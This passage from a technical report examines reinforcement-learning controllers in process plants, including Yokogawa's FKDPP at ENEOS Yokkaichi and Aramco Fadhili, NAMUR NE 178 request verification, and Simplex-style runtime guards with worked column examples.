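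Writing down the limits was just as hard. Facility managers could say whether a given situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements, and some conflicted. At times they ruled out every action, and the plant went back to Trane's rules. Some limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. Sensors stuck, drifted or reported in units that didn't match the constraints. These problems are not specific to setpoint authority. But the clamp and the gate were a large part of the work on this plant, which had twelve targets, although they look trivial on a column with one.

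The evidence is still limited to two three-month trials, which compared learned control with fixed rules, not with MPC. Luo and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning because MPC needs a detailed physical model for each building. This argument concerns engineering cost and does not establish which method would save more energy.

### Chemical plants in 2026

Honeywell (2026) is the clearest recent announcement of a system that acts in a petrochemical plant. In June, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a platform in its own DCS family, after a live demonstration at Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. According to Honeywell, the platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations, so it does more than advise. But Honeywell does not specify whether those decisions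 change setpoints, start equipment or move valves, or within what limits, so Borouge is not yet a confirmed case of setpoint control.

In several pilots, the platform predicted incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. With a stuck outflow valve on the example column, the warning would come at a level of 70% to 75%, which is 10 to 15 minutes before the operating limit, compared with five minutes for the alarm. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* also lists potential efficiency gains of up to 20% and operating costs up to 15% lower for the project, but these are forecasts, not measured results.

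Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, recommends operating points on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Evonik explained in November 2026 that engineers ran more than a million simulated operating scenarios and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The models now find efficient operating points in seconds for processes including the separation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material that takes a lot of energy to isolate from similar molecules. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%.

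COMPAS computes the kind of target that a setpoint writer would send, so connecting it to the loops would be a small technical step. But the company got a useful saving with a person still making each change, which weakens the argument for connecting it. How much automation could add depends on how often the best operating point moves, since a person can easily enter a new target twice a shift but not every five minutes.

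### Requests from outside the core control system

A plant owner who does connect such a system needs a standard way to accept its commands. In March 2025, NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, issued a recommendation for this called NE 178. It builds on an earlier scheme that leaves the existing control system intact and gives outside applications a separate path for reading plant data. NE 178 adds a return path, called Verification of Request. The outside application can request changes through this path but never writes to the plant itself, and software under the owner's control decides whether to make each change.

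Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, worked through the steps from the draft version. For the example column, the request might be to raise the base-temperature target by half a degree. A server first authenticates the sender and checks that it may make such requests. It then tests the request against logical rules that the plant owner has written. Next, software translates the request into the corresponding variable in the DCS, so the sender does not need to know how the plant is wired. The acceptance step checks whether the plant is in a suitable state and any required staff are present. A last check determines whether the change is still needed and possible, after which the DCS receives it. Both sides keep time-stamped logs of each request and reply.

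If a request contains several changes, the plant makes all of them or none. This rule is valuable because a learned controller's changes often make sense only together. For example, the controller might cut the column's steam and feed at the same time. If only the steam were cut, more liquid would flow to the base while the feed continued at the same rate.

In Pakala and Diedrich's demonstration, an outside application sent a request to shut off the supply to a water tank. The software allowed this only if the level was above the midpoint between the tank's upper and lower thresholds, so that the tank would hold a reserve. This rule is sensible, but it checks only the present state. A temperature target takes effect over the following half hour, so the owner would have to write rules that anticipate the effect or add a simulation.

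According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the replies tell the sender the status of its request without revealing internal system information. Withholding that information protects the owner's know-how and gives an attacker less to exploit. But a learned controller may keep repeating a refused request if it cannot tell whether the request broke a rule or the refusal is temporary. Sending a few broad reason codes, such as "try later" and "never permitted", would be a reasonable compromise.

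Suppliers offer similar gateways. Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* describes one that checks every AI suggestion against the machine's state, interlocks, permissions and plant rules before it reaches a controller. Siemens says the gateway also resolves conflicts between AI systems, which matters when more than one of them can write targets.

### Permitted targets that end badly

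All these checks are easiest to apply to the command itself, but a command that is harmless in most conditions can be harmful in others. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that every setpoint stayed within its limits, but not that the resulting temperatures would stay within theirs.

Suppose again that scale has blocked half of the column's outflow valve, so the level loop holds it 80% open. The level is 50% and no alarms are active. The learned controller now lowers the base temperature from 110 to 108 °C in four permitted steps to save steam. Each step leaves more liquid in the base. The level loop would open a clean valve by 5 percentage points per step, from 40% to 60%. The blocked valve needs 10 points per step, so it is fully open after the second step. It can't drain the extra liquid from the third and fourth steps, so the level rises by a quarter of a point a minute.

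The level reaches 70% about 75 minutes after the last step. At that point the learned controller loses its permission and the DCS starts to bring the temperature back, which stops the rise at a little over 71%. So the limit on plant states stops a rise that the range clamp and rate limit do not. But by then the column has lost much of its margin. If the outflow valve sticks shut when the level is at 69%, liquid reaches the 85% limit in under 12 minutes, compared with 35 minutes from normal running.

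An extra rule would prevent this by making the DCS reject any reduction in the temperature target while the outflow valve is more than 90% open. MPC usually handles the same problem by treating valve positions as constraints in its optimisation. A learned controller can do the same if it receives those positions and its designers include them among the limits. However, the designers cannot list every such case, as the cooling trials showed.

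Sensor errors can produce the same effect. At one site, the sensor inside a chiller could read 2 °F higher than the one on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit, which saved energy. After a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would deliver water 2 °F above the limit until the controller adapted, even though 47 °F is well inside the permitted setpoint range of 40 to 52 °F.

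### Poor loops underneath

A learned controller that acts every ten minutes cannot correct an oscillation that repeats every eight. Suppose a sticking steam valve makes the column's base temperature oscillate by 1 °C either side of its target, with a period of eight minutes. The learned controller reads the temperature every ten minutes, so each reading falls a quarter of a cycle further along than the one before. The readings therefore show a false oscillation with a period of 40 minutes. If the learned controller tries to correct it, it adds a real 40-minute oscillation to the eight-minute one. Averaging the readings over a full cycle removes the false oscillation, but the eight-minute one remains.

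The swing also costs money. If the product goes out of specification below 109 °C, the target can be no lower than 110 °C while the temperature swings by a degree. After repairing the valve, the plant could set the target close to 109 °C and save steam without a learned controller. Evonik notes that plants often run with such safety margins to protect quality, and that the margins raise energy use. COMPAS reduces the margin by finding a better operating point. Where bad loops account for most of the margin, maintenance and retuning should come first. Otherwise the learned controller may get credit for savings that a technician could have made, or fail for reasons unrelated to its training. NAMUR has had a recommendation on monitoring and improving regulatory loops since 2014.

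## Letting the learned controller move valves directly in a limited part of the plant

A learned controller that writes setpoints needs a working control loop to carry them out, and some valves do not have one. Operators move these valves by hand because nobody has managed to automate them. Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, and its customer ENEOS Materials argue that a learned controller should move these valves directly, while the loops that already work stay as they are.

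Replacing a good PI loop with a learned controller gains little and gives up a controller whose behaviour is easy to work out. There is more room for improvement on a hand-operated valve, which an operator checks only every 15 minutes between other duties. If the project fails there, the plant still has all its conventional control.

No one has counted how many such valves there are. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*, Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi guessed that many customers would say 50% to 70% of their control points run without manual intervention. Learning would not help with all the rest, since some valves are on manual because they stick or because the plant has no sensor for the variable that matters.

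### A column that operators ran by hand

The ENEOS column in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Its energy comes partly from waste heat produced elsewhere and partly from steam. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or about 96 times a day, to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as they could. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

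Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at ENEOS Materials, explained the choice in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. The team wanted a process that needed frequent operator action and had a clear objective, useful data and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recalled that they had already tried and failed to automate the two valves with the DCS and with advanced process control.

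Suppose the example column has a second reboiler, heated by waste hot water through its own valve. Opening that valve boils off more liquid, so the level falls, and it also warms the base, so the temperature loop cuts the steam. If rain then cools the hot water, both effects reverse. An operator who will not return for 15 minutes has to leave some reserve by taking less waste heat than the column could use and making up the difference with steam. A controller that adjusts both valves together and more often can run with a smaller reserve. Much of the steam saving at Yokkaichi may have come from this, although the companies have not broken the saving down.

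### What FKDPP computes

The learned controller at Yokkaichi came from an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP, which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Dynamic policy programming is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the policy gradually. The policy gives each possible valve move a probability in each plant state. After a batch of simulated operation, the algorithm estimates how much long-run reward each move brings and updates the probabilities:

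π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(η·Q(s,a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of move a in state s, Q is the estimated reward, and η sets how far one batch can shift the policy. Suppose a valve can close a little, stay put or open a little, all equally likely at first. If the estimated rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and η is 0.5, the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%. A second batch with the same estimates changes them to 67%, 24% and 9%. Because each batch shifts the policy by a limited amount, one misleading batch cannot overturn what the policy learned from earlier batches.

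The kernel in the name is a function that measures how similar two plant states are. The algorithm judges a move at a level of 52% mainly from simulated experience at 51% and 53%, and hardly at all from experience at 70%. Each trial therefore informs many neighbouring states, which reduces the number of trials needed. But when the plant is in a state unlike any in the simulations, the policy has little basis for preferring one move to another.

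"Factorial" means the policy treats each valve as a separate factor instead of listing every combination of settings. With 11 possible settings per valve, two valves have 121 combinations, which a computer can handle easily, but ten valves have about 26 billion. Treating the ten valves separately reduces this to 110 settings.

Yokogawa (2022) lists a small number of learning trials among FKDPP's benefits but gives no count for Yokkaichi. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute also says FKDPP finds a robust policy in a limited number of trials, even with many sensors and valves. The claim is plausible given how the algorithm works, but trials on a simulator are easy to run anyway. The whole project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022. A faster algorithm would not have shortened the simulator's construction or the months of review by much.

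The choice of reward probably matters more than the number of trials, because further training can't correct a badly chosen reward. Matsubara calls this choice the key to reinforcement learning. On the example column, the reward might subtract the squared level error and a penalty for steam use. If the steam penalty is too high, the policy will save steam by letting the level drift. If it is too low, the policy will hold the level well but leave the waste heat unused.

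### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, whose Yokkaichi plant then belonged to the chemical company JSR, trained the policy in a dynamic simulator they built from the plant's design information and operating data. Engineers then ran the policy on past plant records to check whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated these checks with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, it was trained further.

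Replaying records can miss errors that build up once the policy controls the valve. Suppose a policy for the example column's outflow valve always proposes an opening two points too small and responds too weakly to the level. In the records, an operator or another controller had set the valve correctly each time, so every proposal starts from a healthy level and looks only slightly off. If the policy set the valve itself, the level would rise by 0.05 percentage points a minute. The rise would be barely visible over 15 minutes, but after ten hours the level would reach the 80% alarm.

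The next stage addressed part of this problem. For six months, operators reviewed the proposed valve positions and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS, so the real column responded to the policy's choices. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, that would give about 17,500 chances to compare a proposal with the column's response. But operators could refuse moves they distrusted, so nobody learned what those moves would have done. The refused moves particularly matter because the policy would make them once it had control.

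The policy controlled the two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. One manager later recalled several phone calls during that time from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had seen its proposals for months and were still uneasy, which suggests that reviewing moves one at a time had not fully prepared them for watching the policy act on its own.

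The order of the stages is sensible, and other plants could copy it, including for controllers that write setpoints. The main drawback is that the stages take up operators' time, so a plant with 20 such controllers would have to shorten the manual stage or put the controllers through it one at a time.

### The boundary around two valves

The ENEOS controller is allowed to write to two valves within rule-based limits, but the company has not published the values of those limits. The DCS alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators can stop the AI. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". How far those barriers can be relied on depends on whether their designers considered the mistakes a learned controller could make.

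Separate limits on each valve are not enough when two valves affect the same variable. On the example column, suppose the limits let the outflow valve open to 60%, 20 points more than it needs, and let the hot-water valve open far enough to boil off extra liquid. Either move alone lowers the level by half a percentage point a minute, so the level takes 70 minutes to fall from 50% to 15%, where the interlock shuts off the steam. With both moves together, it takes 35 minutes. A rule for the pair, such as forbidding a wide-open hot-water valve while the outflow valve is above 50%, would prevent the combination without restricting either valve on its own.

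Plant staff say the fallback is to stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. That means PID loops for most of the plant, but conventional control never managed to run these two valves, so operators would presumably go back to adjusting them by hand every 15 minutes. This was easy in 2022, when every operator had practice. Tanoguchi says operators no longer need to do anything there, so by now some of them may never have run the valves through a rainstorm. One remedy would be to work out in advance a pair of safe valve positions that use less waste heat and more steam and need little attention. The plant would lose some of the saving while the AI was off, but an operator under pressure would have a much simpler job.

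### Four years of use and a 40% saving

The controller ran for all 840 hours of the trial without a manual takeover or off-specification product. In a longer test over the next year, the companies say, it kept working through a range of about 40 °C in outdoor temperature and daily changes in feed composition. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model. It works within 5% of the target level, and the plant's staff want to narrow that to 2%.

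The four-year record is much stronger evidence than the 35-day trial. If serious errors occurred at random, 35 days without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 12 days. Four years without one lower that limit to about one every 16 months. This is good evidence for a controller backed by alarms, interlocks and an operator, but it would be poor evidence if the controller ran without them.

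The figure for four years also depends on the assumption that a single controller ran unchanged, and the accounts differ on whether it did. In 2023 Yokogawa said the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. But according to its later case study, a new and more stable version of the model began work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The companies may have had different shutdowns in mind, or regarded the new version as the same model with adjustments. The accounts do not establish that the controller trained for the 2022 trial could have run unchanged ever since.

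The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam supplied a quarter of the column's heat, the saving would be 10% of the total. The companies have not published the actual share.

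ENEOS Materials was using manual control, so that was the right baseline for the company's own decision, but the comparison does not show how much of the saving required learning. Conventional control has a standard way to combine two heat sources when one is cheap. On the example column, the steam valve would still control the temperature, while a slow second controller opened the hot-water valve until the steam valve settled at, say, 15% open. Steam would then correct for quick disturbances while waste heat supplied the steady load. MPC could adjust both valves at once and also account for the level.

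If one of these methods could have saved 30% at Yokkaichi, the learned controller would deserve credit only for cutting steam use from 70 units to 60, a further reduction of 14%. The plant's earlier attempts with the DCS and advanced process control make this less likely, but neither company has described what engineers tried or why it failed. In 2021 the engineers also had a dynamic simulator good enough to train a policy that worked on the real column, which they may not have had before. They could have used the same simulator to design and tune a conventional scheme, or to supply the model for a nonlinear MPC. Comparing the three on that simulator would have been a small addition to an 18-month project.

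Every account of the deployment comes from Yokogawa, which sells the technology, or from its customer, and the claim that it was the first of its kind rests on Yokogawa's own survey. Neither company has published operating data that would let an outsider recalculate the saving. The strongest evidence is that ENEOS Materials has kept the controller running since 2022, though it could have switched it off on any day, and that its staff want to extend the method to the polymerisation plant downstream. A company is unlikely to keep running a controller for four years if it gets nothing from it. This supports the claim that the controller is useful and dependable on this column, but not the 40% figure.

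### Several learned controllers at Fadhili

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated FKDPP agents now control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. In a typical unit, an amine solution absorbs the acid gases in one column. Steam heats the solution in a second column to drive off the gases, and pumps return the cleaned solution to the first. Circulating too little solution leaves acid gas in the product, while circulating too much wastes steam and power.

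Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's DCS in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, ran more stably, and needed much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

Yokogawa did not list the valves or setpoints that the agents control, or explain how the agents coordinate. Judging by the results, the agents seem to adjust the amine circulation and the steam supply. If the amine flow falls by 12% and each litre still gets the same heat, steam use also falls by 12%, and the pumps need less power. But "amine usage" could also mean the amount of fresh amine the plant buys, since the announcement describes the project as reducing chemical use. Yokogawa also did not identify the baseline for these percentages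 or report how close the treated gas came to its acid-gas limit. If the plant had been circulating far too much amine as a precaution, operators could have saved 10% by reducing the flow manually.

Learned control at Fadhili covers a larger part of the plant than at Yokkaichi, where it is limited to two valves on one column. Several agents run the core of a gas-treating unit, and they interact much more with other controllers and with one another, so coupling is a much larger concern. The three phases were a good precaution because engineers could check each extension before adding the next. They also show how the boundary of learned control can move, because each success makes the neighbouring valves look like obvious candidates, including some that a conventional loop already handles well enough.

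### An AI block in the controller that runs the PID loops

For the Yokkaichi trial, engineers connected the AI to the plant's CENTUM VP control system through a standard software interface for exchanging process data. In February 2023 Yokogawa began offering FKDPP on small industrial computers called edge controllers, and it has also described a server that hosts AI applications alongside the DCS. The latest version of the DCS has the learned controller built in. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that CENTUM R7.02 would include AI functions as standard and go on sale on 19 November 2026.

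Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives a fuller description, but its details are provisional because it is a machine-written summary of an article in the French outlet ActuIA, and no person checked the summary before publication. According to the summary, an AI control block runs in the field control station, the hardware that executes the regulatory loops. The block calculates valve commands from a model produced by FKDPP, and operators monitor it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. Training still takes place on a simulator, and the plant owner evaluates the model before it goes into service.

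This is possible because running a trained policy takes far less computing than training one. A kernel policy that compares ten measurements with 500 stored states needs about 5,000 subtractions and as many multiplications for each decision, which even modest hardware can handle easily. Customers with an existing CENTUM system could also avoid much of the work of integrating a separate computer. There are many potential users, since Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, by Le Fil IA's count. Each would still need a simulator good enough for training, and building it is most of the engineering work.

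Running the learned controller as a block inside the plant's existing controller shortens delays, but this hardly matters for a column like the one at Yokkaichi. Suppose the learned controller runs on a separate computer that reads the plant every 10 seconds and needs two more seconds to calculate and send a command. It then takes seven seconds on average to respond to a change in the process. Even if the outflow stopped completely, the level in the example column would move only about a tenth of a percentage point in that time. The same delay would be serious for the steam-flow loop, which responds in 10 seconds. A block that runs once a second inside the existing controller would cut the average delay to about half a second. Short cycles were already possible without this change, since Tanoguchi said in 2023 that the edge-controller version could run cycles as short as 0.01 seconds.

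Removing the data link helps more when the learned controller moves valves directly, because there is no loop underneath to keep correcting the process if commands stop arriving. The valve simply stays where it is. If the example column's outflow valve froze at 40% and 10% more liquid then reached the base, the level would rise by a tenth of a percentage point a minute and set off the 80% alarm after five hours. When the learned controller runs on a separate computer, the DCS needs a timer to detect that commands have stopped and a rule for what to do next. A block inside the DCS controller doesn't depend on that link, although it can still fail in other ways.

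A familiar display mostly helps operators, because the learned controller appears where every other controller does and its commands appear among the same trends and alarms. But it can also mislead them. When the level is above target, a PI controller opens the outflow valve, so an operator who sees the valve closing knows that something is wrong. A learned controller may close the valve for a good reason, such as detecting a rise in waste heat that will soon lower the level, or for a bad one, and the screen looks the same in both cases. The phone calls at Yokkaichi came from people in this position. It would help if the display showed which measurements led to each move. Le Fil IA reports that R7.02's other AI function, which estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, shows the weight of each variable, but it reports no such feature for the control block.

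European owners will also have to decide whether the block counts as a safety component under the EU's AI Act. According to Le Fil IA, software that only optimises or automates a process does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Whether a block that moves valves counts would then depend on each site's risk analysis, so owners have a practical reason to write down exactly what the block may do.

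If the two kinds of control share hardware, one fault can disable both. The PID loops keep running if a separate AI computer crashes, but they may run late or stop if an AI block overloads a station they share. Those loops could include the ones operators would rely on after switching the AI off. The supplier can reduce this risk by reserving processor time for the PID loops and stopping any AI calculation that overruns. A standby processor protects against broken hardware, but if it runs the same software on the same inputs, a programming error may stop both processors.

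Loading a new model also becomes a change to equipment that runs the rest of the process. Staff at Yokkaichi are building an improved model and are relaxed about it because they can return to the current one. If the block were inside the station, they would need to be sure that installing or removing a model could not disturb the other loops running there. A single fault could also remove the rule-based limits and leave the valves where the last command put them, if the limits run in the same station as the block they restrain. The owner can avoid this by putting the most important limits in a different controller.

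## Giving the learned controller wide authority under a guard that can take over

At Yokkaichi, engineers had to write limits for two valves. A learned controller that moves most of the valves in a unit can combine them in many more harmful ways, and the cooling trials showed how hard it is to list the rules for even twelve outputs. Runtime assurance avoids the need for such a list. A guard accepts any command that leaves the plant in a state from which a simple, verified fallback controller could still rescue it, and switches to that fallback just before a rescue would become impossible. Engineers then don't have to trust the learned controller or know how it works.

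This arrangement gives the learned controller the most room to improve the process. On the example column, it would move the feed, steam and outflow valves together. It could add steam before a feed change reaches the base, and it could cut the feed if the outflow valve stuck, which the level loop cannot do.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for conventional software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the change. Its process ran on several hundred lines of control code whose author had left, and the last attempt to edit that code had stopped production. Sha and colleagues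 wanted plants to be able to try new software without that risk.

Simplex has three parts. A complex controller, which may now be learned, proposes commands. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can keep the plant within its limits from any state in a known set, called the recoverable region. Switching logic checks each proposed command and switches to the fallback if the command could take the plant out of that region.

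Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. A computer can safely use a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, because checking that a list is in order is easy, and a slow, verified program can redo the job if the check fails or the fast program takes too long. A valve command is harder to check, since there may be no single right answer, but the switching logic only has to establish that the plant will still be recoverable afterwards. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers, neither of them learned. The sophisticated normal controller should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for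 over 25 years.

Researchers still build on Simplex. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose it as the layer that protects vehicles and drones while their learned components run.

### The safety argument

Call the recoverable region R. It must have two properties:

1. No state in R breaks a limit.
2. If the fallback acts for one control step from any state in R, the plant is in R again at the end of that step.

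The switching logic admits a learned command only if every state the command could lead to is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts.

The proof is an induction over control steps. Suppose the plant is in R at step k. If the logic admits the learned command, the plant is in R at step k + 1, because the logic admits only commands that keep it in R. If the logic rejects the command, the plant is in R at step k + 1 by the second property. So if the plant starts in R, it stays in R at every later step and never breaks a limit. For a plant that moves continuously, the logic must also check that no limit is broken between one step and the next.

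The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller sends random or hostile commands. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this in 1995 with a pendulum balanced upright by a computer. They invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that the bugs could not make the control worse.

Checking only whether the next state breaks a limit is not enough, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. A plant has inertia, so it can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Suppose the level on the example column is 83.5% and rising by one percentage point a minute. A guard that checks only the next minute predicts 84.5% and lets the learned controller continue. A minute later it predicts 85.5% and calls the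 fallback, which needs three minutes to stop the rise. The level peaks at 87.5%, above the 85% operating limit. Looking further ahead does not remove the problem, because the delay between a mistake and its consequence can be longer than any fixed horizon.

The guarantee holds only if the switching logic has a correct estimate of the plant's state and a prediction that covers every disturbance. The fallback must also work when called, and Sha lists three requirements for this: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it, it runs on time, and it keeps working despite the faults the designers have assumed. The guarantee covers only the limits that someone has written down, so a learned controller could always stay in R and still make an unsellable product.

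### How late the guard can wait

For a single limit such as the column's level, engineers can work out the switching point by hand. Let L be the operating limit, r the fastest rate at which the level can rise, Ts the time between decisions, and Tb the longest time the fallback needs to stop a rise. Suppose the logic reads a level h and leaves the learned controller in charge. By the next decision, the level can be as high as h + r·Ts. If the fallback then takes over, the level can rise by another r·Tb. The peak stays within the limit if

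h + r·Ts + r·Tb ≤ L,

so the latest switching level is

h = L − r(Ts + Tb).

On the column, L is 85%. If the learned controller shuts the outflow valve, the level rises by 1 percentage point a minute. Suppose the logic decides once a minute and the fallback needs three minutes to stop the rise, because valves take time to travel and liquid already on the trays keeps draining into the base. The switching level is then 85 − 1 × (1 + 3) = 81%.

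The recoverable region depends on the level, how fast it is changing and where the valves are, so a single level limit can't define it. At 83% with the level rising at the full rate, the fallback would be too late because the level would peak at 86%, but the column is still recoverable at 84% if the rise is almost over.

If the learned controller can also cut the steam, the level might rise twice as fast, so the switching level drops to 85 − 2 × 4 = 77%. Each extra valve lets the learned controller improve the process in new ways, but also upset it in new ways. The guard has to be set for the worst combination, so it takes over at a lower level, which removes some of the benefit of wide authority.

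Uncertainty shrinks the region further. If the outflow valve may be stuck, the fallback has to cut the feed instead of opening the valve. Cutting the feed works only after liquid has finished draining down the column, which could take, for example, 12 minutes. If the level sensor may read 3 points low, the switching level has to be 3 points lower. The table shows the combined effect, using invented values.

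| What the guard has to allow for | Switching level | Room above the normal 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow shut, fallback needs 3 minutes | 81% | 31 points |
| Outflow shut and steam cut | 77% | 27 points |
| The same, but fallback needs 12 minutes | 59% | 9 points |
| The same, with a sensor error of 3 points | 56% | 6 points |

In the last case, ordinary disturbances would often push the level past the switching point, so the fallback would run the column much of the time.

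This formula is based on the worst possible command, so at 82% it triggers the fallback even if the learned controller is already opening the outflow valve. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes two less cautious methods. One simulates the proposed command for a single step, and the other computes every state the command could lead to, given the uncertainties. Both interrupt the learned controller less often, but they need a model of the plant, whereas the formula needs only r, Ts and Tb.

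### Barrier certificates

With several variables, engineers need a more systematic way to prove that a region is recoverable. A barrier certificate is a function b(x) of the plant's state x that is negative in every unsafe state. If the plant moves according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the fallback's command, the certificate must satisfy

∇b(x)·f(x, u) + σ(b(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which b changes while the fallback is in control. The function σ is zero at b = 0 and increases with b, so b may fall quickly when the plant is far from the unsafe states but must fall more slowly as b approaches zero. At zero, b cannot fall at all, so the plant never crosses the barrier.

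For a simple example on the column, let b = 85 − h and σ(b) = 0.1b, with time in minutes. At a level of 65%, b is 20 and the level may rise by up to 2 percentage points a minute. At 80% the limit is half a point a minute, and at 85% the level must not rise. A usable certificate would also include the valve positions and the liquid on the trays, because the fallback cannot stop a rise immediately.

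*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) turns such certificates into switching rules. The logic predicts b one control period ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if any variable could leave the range in which that error bound holds.

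The rule was tested on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, so the upper limit was 0.4944 kV. In 100 runs, a deliberately bad controller kept pushing the voltage up. The guard switched to the fallback controller at 0.4921 kV on average, 0.46% below the limit and about three control periods before a violation. In the comparison runs, a trained neural network never triggered the guard and brought the voltage to its target faster than the fallback did. In the simplest configuration, the network took 67.5 milliseconds and the fallback took 102.3.

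This early result shows that a guard with a good model need not be very cautious. Damare and colleagues' model agreed with the simulator's voltage to within 0.21% in every configuration, and few models of a chemical plant could be that accurate. In their set-up, the neural network ran on a distant computer, so its commands arrived one control period late, but the switching logic ran beside the simulated plant and used current measurements. For the same reason, the guard on a real plant would belong in the DCS even if the learned controller ran elsewhere.

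### Checking a stored plan

Some good fallback controllers are themselves too complicated to verify in advance. MPC is one, because its commands come from an optimisation that may fail. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduced an architecture that checks a specific plan while the plant runs instead of verifying the controller that made it.

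At each step, the learned controller proposes a command, and a planner adds a sequence of fallback commands that should bring the plant to a state where it can safely remain. The guard simulates the whole sequence. If the simulation breaks no limits, the guard stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If the check fails or takes too long, the guard discards the new sequence and continues the stored one. The proof is again by induction. The guard starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one.

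On the column, the learned controller might propose closing the outflow valve slightly to build up a reserve of liquid. The planner would add a plan to reopen the valve, reduce the feed over five minutes and then hold the column steady. If the level stays below 85% throughout the simulation, the guard allows the move.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle, with 240 state variables in all. Neural networks chose the turns to avoid collisions. Aircraft collided without the guard, but with it the closest pair passed 1,500.5 feet apart, just over the required 1,500. That half-foot margin is an artefact of simulation, since the guard predicted the flights with an exact model. The study still shows that a guard can check a plan for a large system when proving a recoverable region for every state is too hard.

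### Letting the learned controller return

In the original Simplex, a fallback that took over stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the complex controller. This is cautious, but a plant could lose days of better operation after one brief upset. Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues proposed in 2019, returns control to the learned controller when a simulation predicts that it would not trigger the guard again within a set time, or when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. On the column, the guard might take over at 81% and allow a return only below 70%, so the two controllers do not keep alternating.

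Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller after a mistake. While the fallback runs the plant, the neural network keeps generating commands without controlling the plant. A simulator predicts the effect of each command, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region.

Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. After initial training, the network triggered the guard in 100 of 1,000 test runs. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it triggered the guard in 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. In a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes, unsafe runs fell from 1,000 to zero. The rover is the fairer test because the researchers had deliberately undertrained the pancreas controller.

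Plants may want control to return automatically to the learned controller without letting that controller change while it is in service. Engineers could instead collect the rejected commands, retrain the controller on a simulator and test the new version before installing it.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

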